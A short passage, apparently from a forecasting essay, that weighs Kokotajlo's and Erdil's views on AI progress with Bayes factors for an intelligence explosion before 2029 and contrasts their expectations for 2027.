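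Future events will test the first crux unusually well. If an intelligence explosion before 2029 is at least 50% likely on Kokotajlo's view of AI progress, then seeing one would favour his view over Erdil's by a Bayes factor of at least 2.5, and not seeing one would favour Erdil's by at least 1.6. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
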